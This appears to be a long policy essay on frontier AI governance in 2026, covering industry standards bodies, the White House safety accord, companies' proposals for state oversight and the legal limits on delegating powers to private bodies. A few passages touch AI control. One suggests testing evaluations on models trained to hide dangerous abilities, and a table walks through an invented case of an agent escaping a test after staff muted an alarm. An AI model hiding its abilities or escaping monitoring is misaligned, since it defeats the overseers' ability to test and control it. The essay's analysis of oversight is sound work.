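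Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum passes warnings between members, supports safety research and publishes advice on good practice. It can't block a release or fine a member, and a developer can stay out without penalty. In July 2026, Elon Musk's xAI was the only major frontier developer outside it, according to TechCentral. That is impressive coverage for a voluntary group, but the Forum asks little that would give a developer reason to refuse.

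### What Hassabis proposed

Hassabis published his plan in July 2026, after months of briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other AI companies. The companies would pay for most of the new body. His reason, quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), was that the body would need world-class technical staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests.

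The body would test models for cyber and biological dangers, and for deception and other risks from agents. Independent technical experts would hold a majority on the board, alongside members from industry, government and the open-source community. The rules would cover every frontier model, regardless of where it was developed or whether its developer published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

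Sharing a model up to 30 days before release leaves roughly enough time for the lightest audit Brundage and colleagues describe, but not for a deeper one. A body on this schedule could measure what a model can do, but would have little time to examine how the company trained it or handled earlier incidents.

The tests would become compulsory only once they had proved "effective and robust", so it matters who judges them. Companies that dislike the results could say for years that the methods are not ready, while the body's staff would have a reason to declare success early. If every model passes, outsiders can't tell whether the models are safe or the tests are weak. The body could get better evidence by trying its tests on models that researchers had trained to hide a dangerous ability.

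Hassabis expected prestige to attract companies during the voluntary period, because being tested would show that a developer was important. This might work well for companies confident of passing, but those that expect an embarrassing result have less to gain, and their models are the ones the body most needs to test. TechCentral also points out that Hassabis did not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights.

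The plan would have changed how the government and Anthropic dealt with Fable 5, but it might not have prevented the jailbreak, which happened despite long testing before release. The main benefit would have come afterwards, since Hassabis wanted an agreed process for repairing flaws in released models, and Anthropic had to negotiate without one.

### How the government dropped out

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan inside the administration, and for a time a joint founding looked possible. But the White House had shown little enthusiasm for formal regulation. Sriram Krishnan, its senior AI adviser until the end of June, had said there would be no "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines.

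The White House's draft executive order then stalled. In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) attributes this to a lack of support within the administration. The public opposition from the heads of Meta and Nvidia may have contributed to that lack of support.

On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a body based on Hassabis's idea. Nine days later, The Information reported that the three companies planned to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

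The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*, a Bengali account of the plan, adds that it would turn the companies' existing safety promises into specific, checkable standards. This would be useful even if the authority had no powers, because a promise to test "thoroughly" means little until somebody specifies the tests and the results that should delay a release.

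In September, the three companies were still discussing whether the authority would test models itself or only write standards. Writing standards and certifying auditors would be cheaper and could start sooner, but the companies would presumably hire and pay those auditors. If the authority tested models itself, it could compare different developers' models using the same methods, but it would need expensive computing power and access to the unreleased models of three competitors. That access would make it hard to borrow staff from any of them.

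People involved in the plan told The Information that CAISI, the government's testing centre, might lack the skills and money to test the most advanced models. If they are right, the companies had a practical as well as a political reason to build a new body. But the companies could also have offered to pay for more government testing, as drug companies already do through fees to the FDA. A new body gives them much more influence over what the tests cover.

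Prothom Alo reports that the companies had approached two possible chief executives, Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, who led the White House science office under Biden. Either could help the authority win some trust in Washington, although Krishnan's opposition to an "FDA for AI" suggests he might not be eager for it to become a regulator. Hassabis, an advocate of the plan, gave up running Google's AI work in August and said he would spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). He remained chair of Google DeepMind, but he presumably had less power to commit Google's models and money.

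In early December, there was no reliable report that the authority had opened or chosen a chief executive. The companies had given themselves until early 2027, so this doesn't mean the plan had failed. The authority's membership rules, board and penalties, which will largely decide how strict it is, were also unknown.

### What six companies signed in September

The White House accord came five days after the report about the authority. President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" on 29 September. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* describes the accord's four layers of controls and audits. The table applies them to an invented case in which an agent escapes from a test because staff have muted an alarm.

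| Layer | What the company promises | What should happen in this case | What the company still seems free to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to stop them from hacking other systems | The alarm sounds and someone stops the agent | How sensitive the alarm is |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | The team discovers the muted alarm and restores it | How much authority the team has over developers |
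| Outside auditor or evaluator | To let an independent party assess the controls | The auditor tests the restored alarm | Whom to hire and how much to show them |
| Board committee | To have independent directors oversee the teams and auditors | The directors ask why staff muted the alarm | Whether to tell the public |

The layers make sense because each can catch a failure in the one before it. But the auditor assesses whether the controls work "as intended", and the company sets that standard itself. A developer with a weak alarm could pass the audit if the alarm went off when the developer meant it to. The chemical industry's certificates had the same weakness.

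The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House's AI task force met the signers and set some. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that each company had until 31 December to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls were due by 31 January 2027. The auditors had no deadline for finishing their work.

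Under these deadlines, an auditor could start work a month before the company has settled the standards to audit. This may help if the auditor can influence the standards, but otherwise the auditor will have little to measure the company against at first. The wording on the last step is also weaker. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January.

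Meta and Nvidia signed the accord after their leaders opposed a public-private regulator. This fits Manzini's finding that the company most opposed to regulation largely determines what a group will accept. Under the accord, each company is expected to police itself, and no outside body has the right to enter a company or delay a release. Amazon and Microsoft, which both made commitments in 2023, did not sign.

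The signers also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, which is much of what the planned authority would do. If both the meetings and the authority go ahead, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic will be writing standards in two groups, only one of which so far includes Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The smaller group could probably agree on stricter tests, but its members would take on burdens that the other three avoid. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might be tempted to do the difficult work in whichever group requires less of them.

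### When breaking a promise is illegal

A voluntary promise can have some legal force once a company makes it publicly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against businesses that deceive consumers, so it may bring a case against a company that advertises a safeguard but doesn't provide it. In *Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* (2023), Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, described the FTC as charged with enforcing the 2023 commitments.

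The same reasoning could apply to the accord. In a deception case, the FTC generally has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and that it mattered to their choices. The accord would help the FTC show that the claim mattered, because it presents the controls as a way to give customers and the public confidence in the technology. A hospital that chose a model partly because its developer had promised outside audits could fairly say that the promise affected its choice.

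It would be much harder to prove that a company had broken its promise. "Robust" controls could mean almost anything, and a company whose controls failed could reply that robust systems sometimes fail. The December deadlines are easier to enforce, since it is easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor by the end of the year. The FTC would therefore have a stronger case against a company that skipped a formal step than against one whose models were unsafe.

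Enforcing promises may also lead companies to promise less, since a developer creates evidence against itself by publishing a precise limit and risks little by staying vague. A law applies to developers whatever they have promised. An industry body could reduce this problem by requiring every member to state publicly that it follows the body's written standards. If the standards are specific enough, a member that ignored them could face a deception case as well as expulsion.

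This would give the planned authority some outside enforcement before any law empowered it, but companies could not be sure when the FTC would act. The current White House negotiated the accord and might prefer not to embarrass the signers. After the events of June, companies may also worry that officials will choose on political grounds which broken promises to pursue.

### Who gets to write the rules?

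Two days before OpenAI confirmed the plan for a standards body, Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez objected to who would write the guardrails, who could take part and whose interests they would protect, but said he was not against guardrails themselves.

Large companies could use a safety body against smaller ones without fixing prices. They could choose tests that cost far more for a company without its own testing staff. The deepest audits would be a trivial expense for Google but might be a significant one for a smaller developer. The large companies could also ask business customers and insurers to insist on the body's approval, or delay a competitor's model while they argue about the test.

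Hassabis's plan contains two answers to this charge. Independent experts would outnumber the companies on the board, and start-ups would not need to take the tests. But the exemption would end when a smaller company became good enough to threaten the founders. The prestige he hoped to create might also hurt exempt companies before then, if customers saw untested models as second-rate.

Supporters can also reply, correctly, that Gomez runs a competitor and has his own commercial interests, but this doesn't answer the point about who takes part. BetaKit reports that Cohere later signed the Paris Call alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. Cohere's signature is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Gomez's claim to support guardrails.

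The founders could answer the criticism fairly easily by publishing draft standards for comment, charging fees that rise with revenue, and letting a developer appeal to people who don't work for its competitors. Antitrust law is another reason to be careful, because it limits what competitors may agree among themselves. If the founders opened membership, though, the larger group would take longer to agree and might settle on weaker tests.

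### Is self-regulation enough?

Wheeler's objection would apply even if the body treated every company fairly. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, he wants to ensure that AI companies make decisions in the public interest. An earlier Brookings article he co-wrote, *With AI we need both competition and safety*, calls for an enforceable agreement on safety standards that apply to everyone. It warns that without one, some companies will cut corners for profit and leave society to bear the consequences of unsafe products.

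Wheeler's main historical argument, according to TechCentral, is that the Basel committee, which sets standards for banks, and the Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering, succeeded because those who ignored them faced real penalties. He considers a voluntary standard only a suggestion, and adds that a process limited to the companies lets governments appear to be acting.

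These examples differ from the planned authority because governments and their regulators run both bodies, and banks comply mostly because national authorities make them. They are good evidence that standards need someone to enforce them, but little evidence of what happens when companies start alone. The nuclear industry's institute is a closer comparison, but a federal regulator backed it, so its record partly supports Wheeler.

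In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues that AI companies already have internal safety systems, and that they need independent standards and audits instead of a regulator under White House control. The export order against Anthropic makes the worry about White House control more convincing than it would have been a year earlier. But a body that is independent of politicians may still depend on the companies that fund it.

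Others defend self-regulation mainly because it is achievable. After the fight over an earlier California bill, CEPA's *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI* argued that Republican and industry opposition would block a similar federal law, but that self-regulation might be politically acceptable. An essay in City Journal likewise calls self-regulation the best prospect for sensible measures. It cites a poll in which most Democrats and most Republicans did not know which party had the better plan for AI.

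This is a reasonable argument for starting with a private body, but it leaves out how to strengthen one. Political conditions can also change quickly. In September 2026, people in Washington were discussing the loss of control over AI, and even the companies were asking for national standards. A founder who assumes a federal law is impossible might not prepare for a time when one could pass.

### Could the new body take the place of a law?

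Experiments by Malhotra and colleagues found that a united and plausible industry scheme can reduce people's demand for regulation. The accord came closer to such a scheme than most industry programmes do, because it included most of the best-known American developers. On the day they signed it, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

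The signers left room for a law by stating that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". This concession is useful because a legislator can quote it if a signer later opposes the same steps. But it sets no date or test for when to do this, and such a law would only make binding what companies had already agreed to do. The 2023 commitments anticipated regulation more definitely, yet the federal government replaced them with another voluntary text.

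Some supporters would be happy for the arrangement to last. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as a path towards a standard of self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves important questions open. Critics who fear that the accord will displace a law are therefore right that some supporters hope it will, even if the companies don't.

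In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) reject the choice between industry-led rules and strict approval before release. They want Congress to act quickly on rules with an international scope, and to give civil society and people affected by AI a voice in them. Their main reason is public distrust of AI, which a body run by three developers would struggle to overcome.

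There is some evidence against the fear that companies' voluntary promises displace laws. California, New York and Illinois all passed laws on frontier AI after the 2023 commitments. The commitments may have had more effect on Congress, but it was slow to regulate technology long before 2023, so we can't tell how much of its inaction on AI comes from the promises.

Companies also keep making promises that don't lead towards a law. On 4 December 2026, executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon attended the Buckingham Palace launch of AI principles that industry had helped to write. The National notes that the principles were not meant to shape future regulation. Such principles may do no harm, but they take up the attention of the officials and executives who would have to build a body that tests models.

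### A choice or a fallback?

The planned authority looks more like a fallback than an attempt to keep the government out. Hassabis wanted Washington's backing, and his post allowed for either a public-private partnership or an industry self-regulator, according to Prothom Alo. The companies working on the idea first wanted federal oversight, and planned to go ahead alone only after the executive order stalled and the White House told them to agree on standards among themselves.

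But the government's retreat explains only part of the design, because the plan already included industry funding and the comparison with FINRA when it still had federal oversight. The companies therefore seem to have wanted a body that they paid for and could influence, under government supervision. The plan has since lost that supervision but is otherwise the same. FINRA would be a very different organisation without the SEC, because nobody could overrule it when it protected its largest members.

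Supporting federal oversight was also easy for companies in July, when nobody had drafted the rules. Because the order failed, they did not have to show whether they meant it. The industry was divided, and Meta and Nvidia openly opposed the government route. Part of the industry helped to block it, and the rest then had a reason to start a body without the government.

Starting this way could make a later handover easier than it was for organisations founded to prevent a law. Members that first asked for a supervisor would find it awkward to object when one arrived, and the staff would expect it. But the members' wish for a supervisor may fade as they get used to running the authority themselves.

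The authority's charter will be better evidence of the companies' intentions than their July statements. If they still want a supervisor, they could reserve board seats for government, publish the results that would show the tests are ready, and commit to supporting a law by a fixed date. They could do all of this without waiting for the White House. A charter that gave the founders a veto over any transfer of powers would suggest they had come to prefer the fallback.

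## Which state powers will AI companies accept?

In June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal oversight of frontier AI. All three plans included some binding rules, but they differed on whether anyone should be able to stop a company from releasing a model. Their positions are easier to compare if we rank the possible powers by how much each would burden a company.

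### What each power costs

A company gives up the least when testing is by invitation, because it can decline. It gives up more when evaluators have standing access, since people who work inside a company for months will see things it did not plan to show them. A legal duty to hand over information also takes away the company's choice of what to withhold.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system. Companies could be fined up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill would cover a company that sells access to its system only if the system had earned at least $500 million in the previous year, or about $1.4 million a day. A fine of $2 million a day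 could therefore exceed the revenue of the smallest such system, but a company earning tens of billions of dollars a year could pay it for months.

Blocking a release usually costs a company much more than fining it. If a new model would earn $100 million a day (an invented figure), a 30-day block would postpone $3 billion in sales, while 30 days of fines at $2 million a day would cost $60 million. Some customers would also sign with a competitor during the block.

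Limits on training or internal use may burden AI companies the most, because developers use their best models to build the next ones. Suppose a law makes a company wait 75 days before it uses a new model for research, and the new model would make research s times as fast as the old one does. The next model then arrives 75 × (1 − 1/s) days late. The delay is 15 days if the new model speeds up research by 25%, and 50 days if it triples the speed. The same rule therefore causes longer delays as AI contributes more to research.

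This order is approximate. The EU can fine a large company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which could cost more than a short block. A developer with a secret training method may also fear a resident evaluator more than a fine.

### Three plans and a later outline

OpenAI accepted compulsory government tests but not a government veto over releases. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed that CAISI, the federal testing centre, should evaluate the most capable models before release, once it had enough staff and equipment. CAISI could recommend changes, but the company would decide whether to release the model and would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty.

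The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that this requirement would bind companies only as far as CAISI could keep up with their releases. That is a serious weakness because CAISI had no permanent leader as of November. OpenAI has asked Congress to give CAISI more money, faster hiring and access to classified computers, which would help it keep up.

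Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), an industry-funded self-regulatory organization under a federal agency. At first, auditors would check once a year whether each developer had followed its own safety framework. They would work from a fixed set of documents, let the company correct problems before finishing the report, and send the report only to the FARO. Tests against common standards could come later.

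Google was less clear about compulsion. It compared the FARO to bodies that enforce binding rules, but its president of global affairs called the audits "voluntary" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026). In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) calls enforcement the least developed part of the proposals for an AI SRO, because they leave out who checks compliance and what happens when a developer disputes a decision.

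In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed stronger disclosure rules and fines. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and tell an agency about critical incidents within 15 days. An independent evaluator would have access to the full report and the company's most capable models, then publish a review that also judged whether the company had redacted too much from the public version. Fines would rise with the company's worldwide revenue.

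Anthropic offered a range of options for blocking models in June. An agency might forbid new releases or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court first, or let it act only on listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei also called for compulsory testing that month.

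Amodei went much further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits and control over the pace of development. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, summarises the details. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. Companies would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could also set capability thresholds and block models that crossed them without adequate safeguards, even if no danger was imminent.

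| Power | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Compulsory, by government or licensed testers | Compulsory before release, by CAISI, once it is ready | Early government access to models with advanced security capabilities |
| Standing access for evaluators | Regular outside reviews (June); evaluators inside the company, from government or licensed bodies (November) | Regular assessments by organisations that CAISI certifies | Annual audits by professional firms, under the FARO |
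| Compelled information | Risk reports and incident reports, to an agency and partly to the public | Safety frameworks and incident reports; research measurements to CAISI | Public safety frameworks; confidential audit reports to the FARO |
| Fines | An agency seeks them | "Enforceable consequences", with no amount or agency named | Binding FARO rules, with no fines specified |
| Blocking a release | Options for an agency or court (June); government may block (November) | No; CAISI only recommends | The FARO checks safety practices before launch; no explicit power to block |
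| Limiting training or internal use | Government may block both, and sets a waiting period (November) | Not proposed; CAISI tracks progress for policymakers | Not proposed |

Suppose a government tester concludes that a finished model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the developer disagrees. OpenAI's plan would let the company release the model and explain itself in public. Google's early arrangements would have the company tell the FARO that it had followed its own framework. Under Anthropic's narrowest June option, the agency could act only if the company's risk assessment or an independent evaluator had also found a significant danger. Amodei's November outline would let the government block the model.

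A company may also support a power because it doesn't expect anyone to use it much. Common Dreams (2026) quotes two researchers at the AI Futures Project, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, who argue that nobody knows how to reliably predict a model's dangers. If they are right, an agency with the legal power to block models would often lack the evidence to use it, and developers could continue as before with official approval. Amodei's thresholds would partly solve this problem, because an agency could act on a model's capabilities without first proving that the model would cause harm.

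### How far the other companies have gone

Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Nvidia have also shown in public what they will accept.

| Company | Accepted or supported | Refused, opposed or did not join |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | The White House accord of September 2026; its own published safety policy | The EU's code of practice; a public-private regulator |
| Microsoft | Testing agreements with the American and British institutes; the EU code; Hassabis's plan | The September accord, which it did not sign |
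| xAI | A testing agreement with CAISI; the accord; the EU code's safety chapter; Hassabis's plan | The rest of the EU code; Colorado's AI law, which it challenged in court |
| Nvidia | The September accord | A public-private regulator |

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that xAI's chief executive, Elon Musk, proposed in September that leading American and Chinese developers test one another's models before release. This would expose a company's best work to its competitors but give governments no new power. Meta and Nvidia accepted auditors that they would hire themselves, so they may object less to inspection itself than to who holds the power to inspect.

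### What companies do when there is a bill

How a company responds to an actual bill is better evidence of which powers it will accept than a plan it publishes. The leading example is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and several colleagues introduced in the House in July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's main duties as risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments. The requirements vary by the developer's size.

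In return, the bill would have benefited companies by barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains. Displacing state laws with a federal law is called preemption. OpenAI backed the bill in September, and its June plan had already asked Congress to preempt state laws on the same risks.

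Trahan began redrafting the bill after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. On 19 November, she published a summary of a version that would override only state laws weaker than its own rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits and disclosure about recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build their successors with little human involvement). Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

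In September, OpenAI could support compulsory audits and also get protection from new state laws. The redraft would keep the audits but remove most of that protection. If OpenAI supports the redraft anyway, that will be much better evidence that the company accepts the audits themselves.

Anthropic's behaviour on federal legislation has not matched Amodei's outline. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Common Dreams, says the company has used its influence to support only one federal bill, an industry draft of October 2026. That draft would have preempted some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they posed an imminent catastrophic threat. A month later, Amodei wanted an agency that could act well before a threat was imminent, and wrote that a federal law should mostly leave states free to go further.

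Bullock thinks Anthropic now regards its support for the draft as a mistake, but finds that explanation implausible and expects the company to keep opposing strong laws. Anthropic may instead have backed the draft because it seemed the strongest bill that a Republican Congress would pass. The June framework also allowed lawmakers to start with lighter enforcement. But it opposed preemption unless the federal rules were rigorous, so even on a generous reading, the company supported a bill that fell short of its published conditions.

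AI companies resist more openly at the state level. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and the state replaced the law before any court ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes a privacy group's complaint that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Trade associations also oppose state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but the governor signed it. Members can stay silent while their association opposes a bill, so a company's silence does not show that it accepts the bill.

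The state laws that companies praise require relatively little. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that modest ones, which mirrored existing industry practice, became law, while the most demanding failed. OpenAI's plan treats the California, New York and Illinois laws as the foundation for federal rules. Its support for them shows that it accepts duties to publish, report and submit to audits, but these laws have not yet tested whether it would accept an order to hold back a model.

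### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Companies have gone further in practice to accept access for evaluators than any other power. In September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would let outsiders work inside the company with "employee-like access". The company described the terms in October in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six staff members from METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, would get this access. Anthropic could not veto their reports, but it could require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators would see less and have more limited rights to publish.

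OpenAI followed in mid-November with embedded assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

A company's right to have an evaluator's report delayed or redacted can matter a great deal. Suppose an evaluator discovers, two weeks before a launch, that the company has skipped a safety test. If the company gets the report delayed by a month, customers will start using the model before they can read about the omission. A redaction can be worse, because outsiders cannot tell whether the missing paragraph held a trade secret or an embarrassing result. Anthropic recognised this danger in June, when it proposed that evaluators say publicly whether a company's redactions were appropriate.

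The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the commitments excellent but argues that neither company has delivered full employee-like access. Even a company with nothing to hide about safety has intellectual property to protect, which makes such access expensive and inconvenient. That seems a fair explanation, and a law requiring access would face the same difficulty. But a law would strengthen the evaluators' position, because a developer could not end the arrangement after a critical report.

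Amodei suggests that voluntary access might spread anyway through competition for staff. He says recruits who choose Anthropic for a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in that practice. OpenAI's move two months after Anthropic's promise fits this account, although by then both companies had also promised outside checks in the White House accord. Competition for staff could lead more companies to give evaluators access without making them more willing to accept government orders.

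Anthropic has also imposed a small version of its proposed speed limit on itself. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company now waits 14 days after training a new model before using it for research on the next one's capabilities. In the earlier example, that wait would delay the next model by about 3 days if the new one sped up research by 25%, or 9 days if it tripled the speed. The company also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This delay is longer, but outsiders can't tell how much of it Anthropic would have needed anyway.

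### Does building a body make a company more willing?

Supporters of industry-first bodies expect companies to accept state powers more readily once they have helped to build the organisation that will use them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's support for compulsory oversight is not evidence for this, because they published their plans for it in June, before Hassabis's July essay led to their talks about a standards authority.

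They already ran the Frontier Model Forum together, which might have had the same effect. But Meta is also a member, and its head still opposed a public-private regulator. xAI was outside the Forum, yet Musk endorsed Hassabis's plan. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Musk also responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, as did OpenAI's Sam Altman. Seven companies are too few for a proper test, but so far membership in an industry body has not predicted their attitudes well.

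The change in Anthropic's position between June and November fits the claim better. While the company was helping to plan the authority, its position moved from a list of options to a government power over training. But OpenAI and Google were working on the same plan, and Common Dreams still found Amodei's outline more detailed and more explicit about limits than their proposals. If planning the authority had changed Anthropic's position, we would expect some visible effect on the other two companies as well.

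The companies that build safety bodies may be the ones that were already willing to accept state powers. Amodei writes that he began working on AI risks in 2016, well before Anthropic existed, and that its founders wanted to improve safety across the industry. People with those beliefs would probably favour both a standards authority and a regulator, without support for one causing support for the other.

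Leading AI companies may also expect rules to help them. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive asked for it to slow down. Thomas warns that incumbents will want to set membership rules that favor them, because those rules decide who pays and who votes.

Self-interest explains some of Anthropic's proposals better than others. Its June framework would cover only developers with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending, so it would not burden small start-ups. The waiting period would most restrict the company whose model sped up research the most, which might well be Anthropic. It could still benefit a leading company that feared a rival's sudden breakthrough, since the rival would have to wait before building on it.

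The threat of law also rose sharply during the year, first because of the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents, and then because of the election. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House to 173, and 56 in the Senate to 44. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, and a waiting period looks mild by comparison. Amodei published his outline 27 days after the election, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) discussed it in the context of the coming change of power.

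Segerson and Miceli's bargaining model predicts such an offer when the threat grows, but a strong law was far from certain. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in Congress on what a bill should contain. President Trump could also veto a bill, and the Democrats alone would fall well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

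Companies' existing willingness and the growing threat of legislation together explain the record at least as well as the experience of building a safety body does. We could tell these explanations apart if the threat falls. If the FRONTIER Act fails and Congress loses interest, companies that were responding to the threat should stop asking for the state to have blocking powers, while those with a settled belief in regulation should continue. Self-interested companies should keep supporting rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves, and oppose rules that hurt their rivals less.

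We would need to see a reluctant company join a body to find out whether building one has an effect of its own. For example, Meta could join the standards authority in 2027 while Nvidia stayed outside and the prospects for legislation stayed roughly the same. If Meta then supported a specific power that it had opposed before, and Nvidia did not, participation would be a plausible cause. Bullock has suggested the quicker test of writing the bill that Amodei's essay describes and asking Anthropic whether it supports it. The answer would show whether Anthropic means what it says, but Anthropic was already the most willing company, so its support would not show that building a body had changed its mind.

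## How can an industry-built body lawfully be given state powers?

Congress could not simply order frontier developers to obey a body that some of them had built, even if all of them welcomed binding rules. The private nondelegation doctrine requires a government agency to stay in charge of such a body, and courts disagree about how much the agency has to control. Antitrust law also creates a risk for developers that cooperate before Congress acts.

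### Two coal cases

The doctrine comes mainly from two cases about coal. In 1935, Congress let the companies that mined more than two-thirds of the country's coal agree on maximum working hours with the representatives of more than half the miners. Their agreement bound every other coal company. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), calling it "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave power to private parties whose interests were often opposed to those of the companies they could bind. A law that made Meta follow whatever tests Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on would have much the same defect.

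Congress tried again in 1937 with a law that let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld the law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the commission set the prices and the industry only assisted it. Coal companies drafted the terms under both laws, so the decisive difference was that the second gave a public body final authority over prices.

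American SROs still depend on that difference. The Supreme Court last used the doctrine to strike down a federal law in 1936, but challengers have recently had more success in lower courts, mostly in cases against FINRA and the horseracing authority.

### Where the law stood in 2026

The horseracing law of 2020 at first let the FTC check whether the authority's rules fitted the statute, but not whether they were wise. In 2022, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that this gave a private body the final say over the rules. Congress quickly amended the law so that the FTC could cancel, add to or change them. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* points out that the authority's rules still bind the sport unless the FTC chooses to act. The Fifth Circuit accepted the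 amendment but still objected to the authority's power to investigate and punish.

In June 2025, the Supreme Court decided *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a case about a federal fund that subsidises phone and internet service. A private company estimates how much money the fund needs, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimate to set a charge on telephone companies. Under the FCC's rules, the figures count as approved if the agency does nothing for 14 days. The challengers called this a rubber stamp. The Court upheld the arrangement six to three because the company only advised and the FCC remained free to decide otherwise. For anyone designing an AI body, the ruling suggests that an agency may rely heavily on private experts, although the company in that case produced forecasts and could not punish anyone.

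The Supreme Court then told three appeals courts to reconsider their horseracing cases. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky and Ohio, upheld the law in December 2025. In June 2026, the Fifth Circuit again ruled against the authority's subpoenas, searches, suspensions and fines. *5th Circ. Says FTC Can't Outsource Horse-Racing Enforcement* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the court did not think *Consumers' Research* had changed the question. The Eighth Circuit had not yet ruled when Mondaq reviewed the cases and said it expected the Supreme Court to settle the disagreement.

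The two courts mainly disagree about timing. The FTC can review a penalty after the authority has imposed it, and can write rules that restrain the authority's inspectors. The Sixth Circuit considers that enough control. The Fifth Circuit objects that by the time the FTC reviews a penalty, the authority has already chosen whom to investigate and what to charge them with, which is a large part of enforcing a law.

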